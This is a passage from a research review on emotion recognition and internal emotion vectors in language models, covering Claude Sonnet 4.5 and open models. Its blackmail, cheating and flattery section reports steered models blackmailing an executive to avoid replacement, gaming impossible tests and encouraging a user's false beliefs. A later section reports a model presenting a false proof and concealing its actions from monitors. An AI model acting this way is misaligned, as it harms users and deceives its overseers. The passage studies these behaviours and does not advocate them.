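The best models can thus infer a stranger's negative emotions from a written account at least as well as another person can. This result doesn't depend on expert opinion or majority vote. The deficit on positive emotions is less certain than it looks in the table, where the F-scores are averages over individual accounts. When Sun and colleagues pooled all the labels instead, Claude scored 0.535 and the human readers 0.525.

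Sun and colleagues also conclude that the models fall short when they explain in words how the writer saw the event, but the evidence for this is mixed. The models' explanations shared slightly less wording with the writers' own than the human readers' explanations did. However, human judges found 57% of the two strongest models' explanations consistent with the writer's, compared with 45% of the human readers'.

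When the models worked from their own explanations, their guesses got worse. GPT-5.2's F-score for negative emotions fell by 0.103 and Claude's by 0.055. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' explanations exaggerated the emotions. Reasoning step by step had helped in Gandhi and colleagues' study, but there the models were scored against what most people would say about an invented character. Reasoning may help a model predict the typical reaction but make it worse at judging what a particular person felt.

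### Culture and hidden feelings

Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests come from Australia and Switzerland and that the right response may differ elsewhere. It may even differ between people in one country. Before using the STEM and the STEU, *The Personalization Trap* (2025) had nine annotators look for questions whose answer might depend on who the person is, and then dropped nine questions from each test, about a fifth of the total.

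Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on 480 items in both Chinese and English. All nine were worse at recognising hidden emotions in English, where GPT-5 fell from 57.6% to 31.9% and no model exceeded 38.3%. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The answer marked correct is dissatisfaction, but most models chose one closer to hurt. Such scenes depend on rank and politeness, so the translation may have lost some of the cues, or the answer key may fit Chinese readers better than English ones. Without scores from people in each language, it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the models.

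### Naming a feeling and responding to it

Lv and colleagues also had the models reply to people in emotional situations and ranked the replies by pairwise comparison. GPT-5 came second on the questions with fixed answers in both Chinese and English, but its replies ranked last of nine in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2's replies ranked first in English, although it got only 46.9% of the English questions right. *AttuneBench* (2026) similarly found that, across 11 models, rankings for following a person's emotions, predicting their behaviour and preferences, and writing replies were largely independent.

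A poor reply doesn't prove that a model failed to use the emotion it had recognised. One user described preparing a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a structured set of options for talking to him. The Chinese model Doubao dwelt on the hurt, pointing out that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 had responded to the emotion, but in a style that scored worse in the comparisons. In English, it came second for helping people regulate their emotions but last for matching their mood and for sounding natural, differences that a single ranking for "responding well" hides.

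Recognising a crisis matters more for safety than sounding natural. GPT-5 chose the correct level of psychological crisis in 72.8% of the Chinese cases and 64.4% of the English ones, while GLM-4.5 did so in only 33.9% and 45.6%. Most models overestimated the danger more often than they underestimated it, the opposite of the under-triage researchers found in some physical emergencies.

### Emotional tone in the question

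People who ask for medical advice are often upset. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's emotional tone changes a model's answers to otherwise identical questions. They put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, including MedQA's medical exam questions. One fear sentence was "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here."

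Adding the sentence had little effect on MedQA accuracy in all three models tested. Strengthening the wording from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference. Sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o, though this comparison covered only one model and 219 questions, too few to detect a small difference.

The effects were similarly small on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage correct, with the lowest and highest results across the six emotions.

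| Model | Original question | Emotional sentence in front | Emotional version with the question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 94.6–95.4 | 88.4–93.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 92.9–94.9 | 87.0–92.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.6–95.1 | 87.2–93.3 |
| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 93.7–94.2 | 86.7–92.7 |

An emotional sentence lowered scores by at most 1.8 points, for anger in GPT-OSS. Rewording the problem lowered them by up to 7.8 points, although some of the rewordings may have made the problem less clear. Emotional sentences had larger effects on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

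Individual answers can change in opposite directions even when the average change is near zero. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose the most helpful emotion for each question. On all five benchmarks where they tried it, the network did at least as well as the average result of using one emotion for every question. They conclude that emotional tone carries a weak signal that depends on the question. However, they compared the emotional sentences with no sentence at all. Six unemotional sentences might have changed as many answers and given the network as much to choose from.

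The MedQA result is reassuring for exam questions, which give complete facts and fixed options. The added sentences expressed feelings about the task, but a patient's fear also affects which symptoms they mention and how they describe them. Zhao and colleagues note that emotion may matter more in longer conversations and open-ended answers, which is how chatbots usually give medical advice.

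## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model's answers can show that it names emotions well, but not how it represents them or whether those representations affect its other behaviour. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which investigates both questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they computed a direction in the model's hidden states. They call these directions emotion vectors, but the term implies nothing about whether the model feels emotions. They then shifted the hidden states along some of these directions to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

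### From stories to vectors

For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. Sonnet 4.5 was prompted not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

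Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories back through the model and computed each vector in four steps:

1. Average the hidden states of each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. Subtract the average over all the emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which hidden states vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

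If m is the average for one emotion, the last two steps are

v = m − (average of m over all 171 emotions)

v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are principal components of the hidden states for neutral text. They are directions of length 1 that together account for half of the variation in those states. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the "afraid" stories averaged (4, 1) while all emotions together averaged (1, 3). Then v would be (3, −2). If neutral text varied mainly in the second number, p₁ would be (0, 1), and removing it would leave (3, 0).

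Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the subtraction also removes most of the effect of topic. The last step reduces the influence of features unrelated to emotion, and the main findings held without it. Most of the analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

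The stories avoid the emotion words, as instructed, but still use stock gestures. In two of the five sample stories for "nervous", someone wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and in two of the five for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack. The vectors could therefore partly reflect Sonnet 4.5's habits when writing about an emotion.

### Checks on other text

Sofroniew and colleagues then applied the vectors to a large collection of documents and chats unrelated to the stories. Each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also calculated which words each vector would make more likely if it acted directly on the model's output. For the "desperate" vector, these included "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and for the "sad" vector, they included "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The stories for "desperate" were not supposed to contain that word,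 so the vector seems to represent something more general than the stories' vocabulary.

Another check used 12 messages from imaginary users, including one whose dog had just died and one with a burglar at the door and a dying phone. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out, although no message named that emotion. But some messages came close, such as the guilt message, which ends with "I feel terrible", and the anger message, which ends with "I want to scream". A word-based classifier might therefore have done well too.

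### A cheerful message about an overdose

A stricter test used two prompts that differ by a single digit. In both, a user says they feel great, have just taken Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) and no longer have any pain, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one prompt, which is safe, and 8,000 mg in the other, which can be life-threatening.

The early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference peaked at the colon before the reply. The researchers also varied the dose in a message about back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, reports that as the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

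The message is cheerful and contains no sign of fear. To tell the two versions apart, the model must have learned in training that 8,000 mg of this drug is dangerous, apply that fact to this user's dose, and connect the result with the concept of fear. The Tylenol message therefore combines the general facts tested by medical exam questions, the information about one patient tested by discharge notes, and the understanding of emotions tested by stories like Amy's.

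The design also addresses the main weakness of many medical probes, which is that they may respond only to wording. A classifier that had learned only the words frightened people use would give both versions nearly the same score. For the Medicaid messages and the discharge notes, wording alone might explain much of the probes' results.

Repeating the swap with a harmless substance would help show whether the signal follows the danger or just the bigger number (8,000 mg of sugar is about two teaspoons). The example shows that the signal can be recovered, but not whether the "terrified" vector makes the model more likely to warn this user. The researchers tested the effects of emotion vectors on other tasks.

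### How the 171 vectors are arranged

Sofroniew and colleagues identified the main dimensions along which the 171 vectors differ. The largest accounts for 26% of the variation and runs roughly from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. For 45 of the emotions, the first dimension had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with their ratings of arousal (how intense it is).

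Vectors for similar emotions were mostly close together, though some placements were odd. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups, "amazed" and "awestruck" were placed with fear, and "infatuated" and "nostalgic" with despair and shame.

The researchers don't find this structure surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns words or texts into vectors, might show something similar if applied to the stories or even the emotion words alone. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) had already found a simple emotional structure in language models that held across eight datasets and five languages. The structure is therefore a useful check that the vectors relate to emotion, but it reveals little about Claude in particular.

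### Whose emotion the vectors track

The user and the assistant often share a tone, which makes it hard to tell whose emotion a vector reflects. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about, and the model replies that such pains need proper attention. Vector readings during the reply correlated more strongly with readings at the colon just before it (0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). By the colon, the vectors seem to reflect the reply the model is about to write.

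The researchers also created dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. The same two sets worked for a human user, for the assistant and for two strangers called Person 1 and Person 2, and the researchers found no set specific to the assistant.

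The directions for the other speaker's emotion seem to include a reaction to that emotion. When the researchers added the "other speaker is afraid" direction while the model answered the greeting "Hi, Claude", the model offered reassurance. With the "other speaker is angry" direction, it apologised. The "other speaker is surprised" direction had a less sensible effect, and the model welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

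### Local and lasting emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues call emotion vectors "local" because they follow the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors track her grief while it writes about her. This differs from a person's mood, since someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

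Earlier context still has an effect. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active in the "really good" version throughout the party description, and the difference was very pronounced just before the reply. Attention can retrieve information from earlier words whenever it becomes relevant, so the model doesn't need a lasting mood to produce this effect.

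Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues that began by describing one character's emotion, and varied whether the character showed it. They trained a single logistic probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, using hidden states from that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Probe accuracy on held-out dialogues |
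|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Talks about other people | 82.6% |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, so these scores are weak evidence that the model keeps track of a feeling nobody is expressing. When they ran the probe on ordinary documents, it barely responded, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The table also gives a reason for doubt, because the probe did better when characters talked about other people than when they expressed the emotion themselves.

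The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so any quirk of the prompts would have helped the probe on both. Triage probes trained on one version of a case and tested on another have a similar problem. The probe's failure doesn't prove that Claude has no lasting emotional state, because such a state could take a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Steering the model's preferences

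To test whether the model uses the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues began with its stated preferences. They listed 64 activities and asked it to choose between every two of them in both orders, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which chess players use as ratings. In the usual form of the system,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

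where A and B are the two scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74). Much of this reflects the divide between harmful and harmless activities. Without the 16 activities that the researchers labelled unsafe or misaligned, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.49 for "blissful". The model's favourite activity, openly admitting uncertainty, activated the "blissful" vector less than working on something "genuinely boring" did.

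The researchers then repeated the questions while adding a vector to the hidden states at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the formula above, if two activities originally had the same score, the one with the added vector would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

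The researchers tested 35 vectors in this way. Those that had correlated most strongly with preference also changed the scores most (r = 0.85). General disruption is unlikely to have produced that pattern, so the vectors' content must matter.

It is less clear that the model's preference for the same activity increased. The added vectors were half as long as a typical hidden state, which makes for very strong steering. At a somewhat lower strength, the "blissful" vector led the model to describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At full strength, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore have come from a change in how the model interpreted the activity.

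The link between preference and pleasantness may also differ between models. In Sonnet 4.5, vectors for pleasant emotions tended to be associated with preferred activities, and vectors for intense emotions with less preferred ones. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites a later Anthropic analysis in which task preference correlated with emotional intensity (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22).

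### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Much smaller pushes had large effects on how the model behaved under pressure. In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced. It learns from company emails that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In the cheating test, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can say that this can't be done, or pass by exploiting a pattern in the test lists without solving the general problem. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when the push was 5% of a typical hidden state's length.

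| Behaviour | Vector | Pushed away from it | No push | Pushed towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | "Desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | "Calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating | "Desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating | "Calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. The blackmail test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

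Pushing the model towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant. The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" are hard to explain as general damage to the model. But these comparisons are all between emotion vectors, and random pushes of equal size, like those Khan and colleagues used, would be a stricter control.

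In the example of cheating under the "desperate" vector, the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation. In the terms used for medical models, it used the information without stating it. Steering the model away from "calm" led to just as much cheating on this task, but with outbursts in capital letters.

Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more inclined to flatter users or agree with false beliefs, while steering it away from them made it harsher. This matters for people who turn to a chatbot in distress. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. When steered towards "loving", it encouraged the belief. When steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and demanded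 that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

### What post-training changed

Language models first learn to predict text, and post-training then turns them into assistants. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, again at the colon before the reply. They assumed the vectors meant the same thing in both versions.

After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" were more active, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less so. The shifts were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (r = 0.90), which suggests a general change of tone. The vectors seem to come mostly from the earlier training on human text.

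In one of the difficult messages, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot understood them. The earlier version of the model said it was honoured by the user's trust but concerned about their isolation. The final version called the isolation a warning sign. The "weary" and "gloomy" vectors were more active just before the final version's reply than just before the earlier version's. The local character of the vectors suggests that the model was about to write a more sober reply, which is a simpler interpretation than that the model was sad.

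### Representing an emotion, acting on it and feeling it

A model represents fear if some internal pattern stands for fear across different contexts. It behaves as if moved by fear if changing that pattern changes its behaviour in roughly the way fear changes a person's. It feels fear only if it experiences being afraid. There is good evidence, above all from the Tylenol messages, that Sonnet 4.5 represents fear. The steering tests support the claim that it behaves as if moved by some emotions, particularly desperation. None of the experiments tests whether it feels emotions.

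Sofroniew and colleagues describe the model as having "functional emotions", meaning human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that depend on its internal emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply that the model has subjective experience. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to the use of "memory" for laptops. A laptop stores and retrieves information, but nobody thinks it experiences remembering. Rust adds that a different word would probably cause less confusion, but that good alternatives are hard to find.

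Anthropic defends using emotion words for the model because a word like "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with known effects on its behaviour, and people who refuse to use such words may overlook those effects. The company suggests monitoring the vectors for early warning of bad behaviour. It also warns that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to hide the underlying pattern instead.

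The wording can still mislead the public. At the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Olah (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the paper, said that his team had found states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added that he didn't know what this meant. The encyclical denies that AI can feel joy or pain, and Futurism's *Eating and Having Cake* presented the two statements as seemingly contradictory. Taken strictly, they are compatible, because a state can function like joy in some ways without anyone feeling joy.

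### Emotions or situations?

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their vectors come from artificial stories and probably still reflect some of those stories' peculiarities. Behaviours such as blackmail have many causes besides the emotion concepts. They may also have missed representations specific to the assistant, and they studied only one model in depth.

Peiris thinks the model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being under observation, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so an average over emotional stories would also pick up the situations. On this view, the "desperate" vector roughly represents "no legitimate way to succeed", and steering with it works because that situation and desperation usually occur together.

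Some of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, the vector for paranoia made the model more careful, but so did a vector for a perfectionist personality, which is not an emotion. In another, the model gave up on an impossible proof and presented a false one. Activation of the "desperate" vector fell once the model had settled on a trick, and activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented the result. Peiris argues that these changes follow the stages of the task rather than whether the model has succeeded.

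The false proof is weaker evidence than it seems, since people also feel satisfied with wrong answers. Many psychologists would also reject such a sharp distinction between the two explanations. Gandhi and colleagues based their stories on appraisal theory, which ties emotions to how people see their situation. On this view, a representation of "my goal is blocked and I am running out of options" would be a large part of desperation.

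The difference matters for monitoring. Anthropic analysed episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, but did not publish emotion vector readings for them. Other internal features, for concealment and avoiding suspicion, were active. If the emotion vectors did not change in those episodes, an alarm based on them would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour. Peiris proposes checking this, which Anthropic could easily do.

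The Tylenol result fits both accounts, because the "terrified" vector could represent either fear or a person in serious danger. For a medical chatbot, a representation of danger would be at least as useful as one of fear.

### What the critics think is missing

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that a system without a body or feelings could have emotions in the functional sense, but argue that Claude hasn't been shown to have them. In people, an emotion helps a person interpret a situation and then reorganises how they deal with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross find only partial evidence of emotional interpretation in Claude, and no evidence of this kind of reorganisation. They think the vectors are closer to the meanings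 of emotion words than to emotions.

One of their arguments is that the same emotion produces varying patterns of brain activity, whereas Claude has one consistent vector for fear. But that vector is an average over 1,200 stories. Averaging gives a single direction however much the individual stories vary, so the vector doesn't show that Claude represents fear the same way each time.

Goldenberg and Gross's argument about reorganisation is stronger, because Sofroniew and colleagues mostly measured what the model wrote or chose. Goldenberg and Gross go further and state that nothing like a narrowing of attention takes place, but this remains untested. The model's structure is fixed, but which earlier words it attends to depends on its hidden states, so an emotion vector could in principle direct its attention towards threats.

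Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether the vectors play the role that pleasantness and unpleasantness play in people. Williams finds that they meet some basic conditions. They distinguish positive from negative, vary in strength and respond to events without anyone asking the model how it feels. But a belief about someone else's feelings could meet the same conditions. A good feeling should also make the model seek more of whatever caused it, and a bad feeling should make it seek less. Moods also bias attention, memory and judgement in people and animals, but nobody has tested whether these vectors do the same.

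Williams sees little evidence that the vectors motivate the model in this way. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with individual emotions but never along the general dimension of pleasantness, and steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The preference experiment deserves more weight than Williams gives it, because adding pleasant emotions to an activity made the model choose it more often. However, the model was choosing between descriptions, and strong steering had distorted some of them.

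Williams also leaves open whether the vectors have what he calls "mineness", the quality that makes a person's pain their own, unlike their belief that a friend is in pain. The vectors apply equally to the assistant, the user and characters in a story, and they respond similarly when the assistant plays a sad character. This fits a model that tracks the emotions of characters, including one called Claude. Williams notes that people also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's, so the overlap doesn't settle whether the vectors have mineness. *Functional Emotion Without Character (2026)* raises the related question of when such states belong to an agent and form part of its character.

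The model's own reports don't settle whether it has feelings either. When the researchers prompted Sonnet 4.5 to say how it felt, it described itself as engaged and attentive but uncertain whether this resembled human feelings. When they added the "happy" vector, it said it felt "quite content". This answer is consistent with the vector producing a feeling that the model could report, but also with the vector only making happy words more likely.

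## Emotion in open models: repeated findings and stricter controls

Researchers have also searched for emotion directions in open models, which, unlike Claude, anyone can download and inspect. They have repeatedly found that emotion is easy to read from hidden states and that adding an emotion direction changes what a model writes. It is less clear how much the models rely on these directions when nobody alters their hidden states, or whether the directions represent separate emotions, such as fear and anger, or just general pleasantness.

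### A direction for positive and negative

Research on sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) came first. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They wrote short film reviews from a template, each with two positive or two negative words, and used five methods to find a sentiment direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions were similar to one another (cosines of 0.73 to 0.99) and almost unrelated to a random direction.

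A direction derived from adjectives might only track whether individual words are positive. Tigges and colleagues tested this with 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail". Between the first and tenth layers, the reading at the negated word switched between positive and negative in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. The model had combined the word with its context, which a simple count of words can't do.

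The researchers also tested whether the models use the direction. As a model read a real film review, they replaced its hidden state's component along the direction with the component from a review of the opposite sentiment. The best direction flipped a Pythia model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. However, the researchers had trained the best direction to change the output, and a direction computed as a plain difference of means flipped only 17.4% of answers.

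Removing the sentiment direction altogether eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews. On a balanced set, this would lower accuracy from 90% to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas eliminated 36%, so the model seems to collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. A probe applied only to the emotional words would miss this. A single direction may still be too simple a description of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the event constant and examines whether the representation of sentiment also depends on how a speaker uses it.

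### Across datasets and languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for a whole space of emotions. They began with artificial data in which neutral sentences had been rewritten to express different emotions. From the hidden states of these sentences, they extracted the main directions of variation in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They then turned to eight datasets of text written by people, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries. (The paper counts five languages, but its list covers English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French.)

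For each emotion, the average hidden state in the human-written text pointed in a similar direction to the average in the artificial text. The cosines averaged 0.83 to 0.94 and were about as high in other languages as in English. Distances between emotions carried over less well, and about half of the layers in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo distorted them severely.

The first axis of the space resembled pleasantness, as in Claude. Reichman and colleagues interpret the next three as control, approach or avoidance, and arousal. They inferred these labels from the order of a few emotions along each axis, so the later ones are tentative.

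They also counted how many individual neurons could distinguish one emotion from the rest with an AUROC above 0.9. In Llama, an average of 75% of neurons per layer could do this for six basic emotions, and 98% could for sadness. When nearly every neuron separates sad text from other text, the texts probably differ in something broader than emotion, such as style. Length could also matter, because the researchers scored each neuron by its highest activation in the text, and a longer text has more chances of producing a high value.

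The researchers trained a small network for each emotion to change which emotion a model identifies in a text. Each network shifts the model's hidden state within the emotion space. Llama named the target emotion 9% of the time before the shift and 83% afterwards on English text, and 8% and 84% in the other languages. Because the training rewarded exactly this outcome, the result shows that the emotion space can control which emotion the model identifies, but not that the model normally uses that space to identify emotions.

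Other transfer tests have been less encouraging. According to Khan and colleagues, *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) examined transfer between datasets and between prompts, and reported limits in the models' reasoning about emotion.

### Layer by layer

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) measured where in a model emotion is easiest to read. They assembled about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments and trained probes to sort them into six emotions and "neutral". Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

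| Depth in the network | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Last layer | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The result in the top row only reflects where Zhang and Zhong applied the probe, so it isn't evidence that the words alone contain no information about emotion. They used the hidden state at the last token. Before the first layer, that state contains no information about earlier words, and in a chat format the last token is the same for every text.

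The gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's stated answers almost disappeared in larger models. Qwen3-0.6B named the right emotion 51.0% of the time, while its probe scored 71.7%. The figures were 78.7% and 80.6% for Qwen3-8B, and 76.8% and 77.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison uses the same measure for the probe and the stated answers, unlike the one in the Medicaid study.

The labels are a weakness because another model, Qwen3-32B, assigned them all and also rewrote or invented many of the texts. One example in the paper is labeled "sadness" but reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" The probes partly learned to predict how Qwen3-32B labels text, including its mistakes.

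Zhang and Zhong also report that the user's emotion remains detectable hundreds of tokens into the model's reply, longest for anger and fear. This signal could come from the reply's own words rather than from information retained from the user's message. For example, a long reply to a frightened person usually contains reassurance, which a probe could use to detect the fear. Running the same reply through the model without the user's message would show how much of the signal comes from the reply alone.

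*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) includes a word-based baseline, which Zhang and Zhong's study lacks. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to distinguish ten emotions in people's descriptions of situations. The best probe, at layer 11, correctly classified 63.6% of unseen texts, compared with 54.6% for a classifier based on word counts and 10% for guessing. The word-count classifier therefore achieved about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over chance (44.6 of 53.6 points).

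The remaining nine points are probably not due to chance, because the test used 800 texts. They are better evidence of encoding than the results of the study of clinical evidence strength, in which a classifier using words alone beat every probe. But a word count treats "scared" and "frightened" as unrelated, while the model learned from its training text that they are similar. A classifier using fixed word vectors would show how much of the nine points comes from synonyms and how much from understanding the situation.

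Bollepally and colleagues also had the model reply as a medical assistant. Its replies were less aligned with the user's emotion than the user's messages were, with the average cosine with the direction for that emotion falling from 0.239 to 0.125. The drop was largest for "furious", while alignment rose slightly for "grateful". An assistant shouldn't reply furiously to a furious user, so a lower score can mean an appropriate reply, and the score can't be used to measure empathy.

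### Circuits for expressing emotion

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3.2 3B writes in an emotional tone, which is a different task from recognising an emotion in a text. They described everyday events without using emotion words and instructed the model to respond to each event with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They computed emotion directions much as Sofroniew and colleagues did, but subtracted the average over the six emotions separately for each event.

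They then removed the instruction and added the directions at layers 11 to 20. On new events, the model expressed the intended emotion 91.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o-mini with manual checks. The push at each of these ten layers was eight times the root mean square of the hidden state's numbers. For a state with 3,072 numbers, that is 8/√3072, or about 14% of its length. By comparison, Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's blackmail rate with pushes of 5%.

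To find the parts of the network responsible, Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they push the hidden state along an emotion direction. They ranked attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, by how much switching each one off lowered the hidden state's reading along that direction. Switching off the top two to four neurons per layer lowered the reading sharply, and switching off as many as 128 lowered it little further. A drop was expected because they had selected these neurons for pushing along the direction, so it is more informative that so few neurons produced most of the drop.

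This can be consistent with Reichman and colleagues' finding that most neurons are selective for emotion, though the two seem to conflict. Many neurons may respond differently to sad text, so that sadness can be detected from their activity, while only a few make the model more likely to give a sad reply.

Wang and colleagues combined the neurons and attention heads into what they call emotion circuits. Controlling these circuits directly produced the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 98.96% for simply instructing the model, so the circuits are more useful for explaining emotional expression than for improving it.

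### Why steering strength is hard to compare

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. Jeong also measured how far each hidden state moved along the emotion vector. At similar settings, the "happy" vector moved hidden states by 16 units in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and by 7,591 units in the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

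Jeong attributes much of the nearly 500-fold difference in the happiness measurements to how hidden states are arranged, so the difference doesn't mean that Gemma represents happiness that much more strongly. In some models, these states all point in nearly the same direction whatever the text is about. Emotionally neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with one another in the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.99 in the instruction-tuned Gemma. But Jeong's attempt to correct for this made Gemma's values diverge further.

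Hidden-state length may explain more of the reported movement, because Jeong set each push as a fraction of the hidden state's length but reported the movement in raw units. A 2% push moves a state of length 10 by 0.2 and a state of length 10,000 by 200, even if the effect on the text is the same. Dividing the movement by the length would test this explanation.

The shared direction also affects comparisons between datasets. Reichman and colleagues' cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 would be weaker evidence of agreement if the averages they compared still contained a component common to all text.

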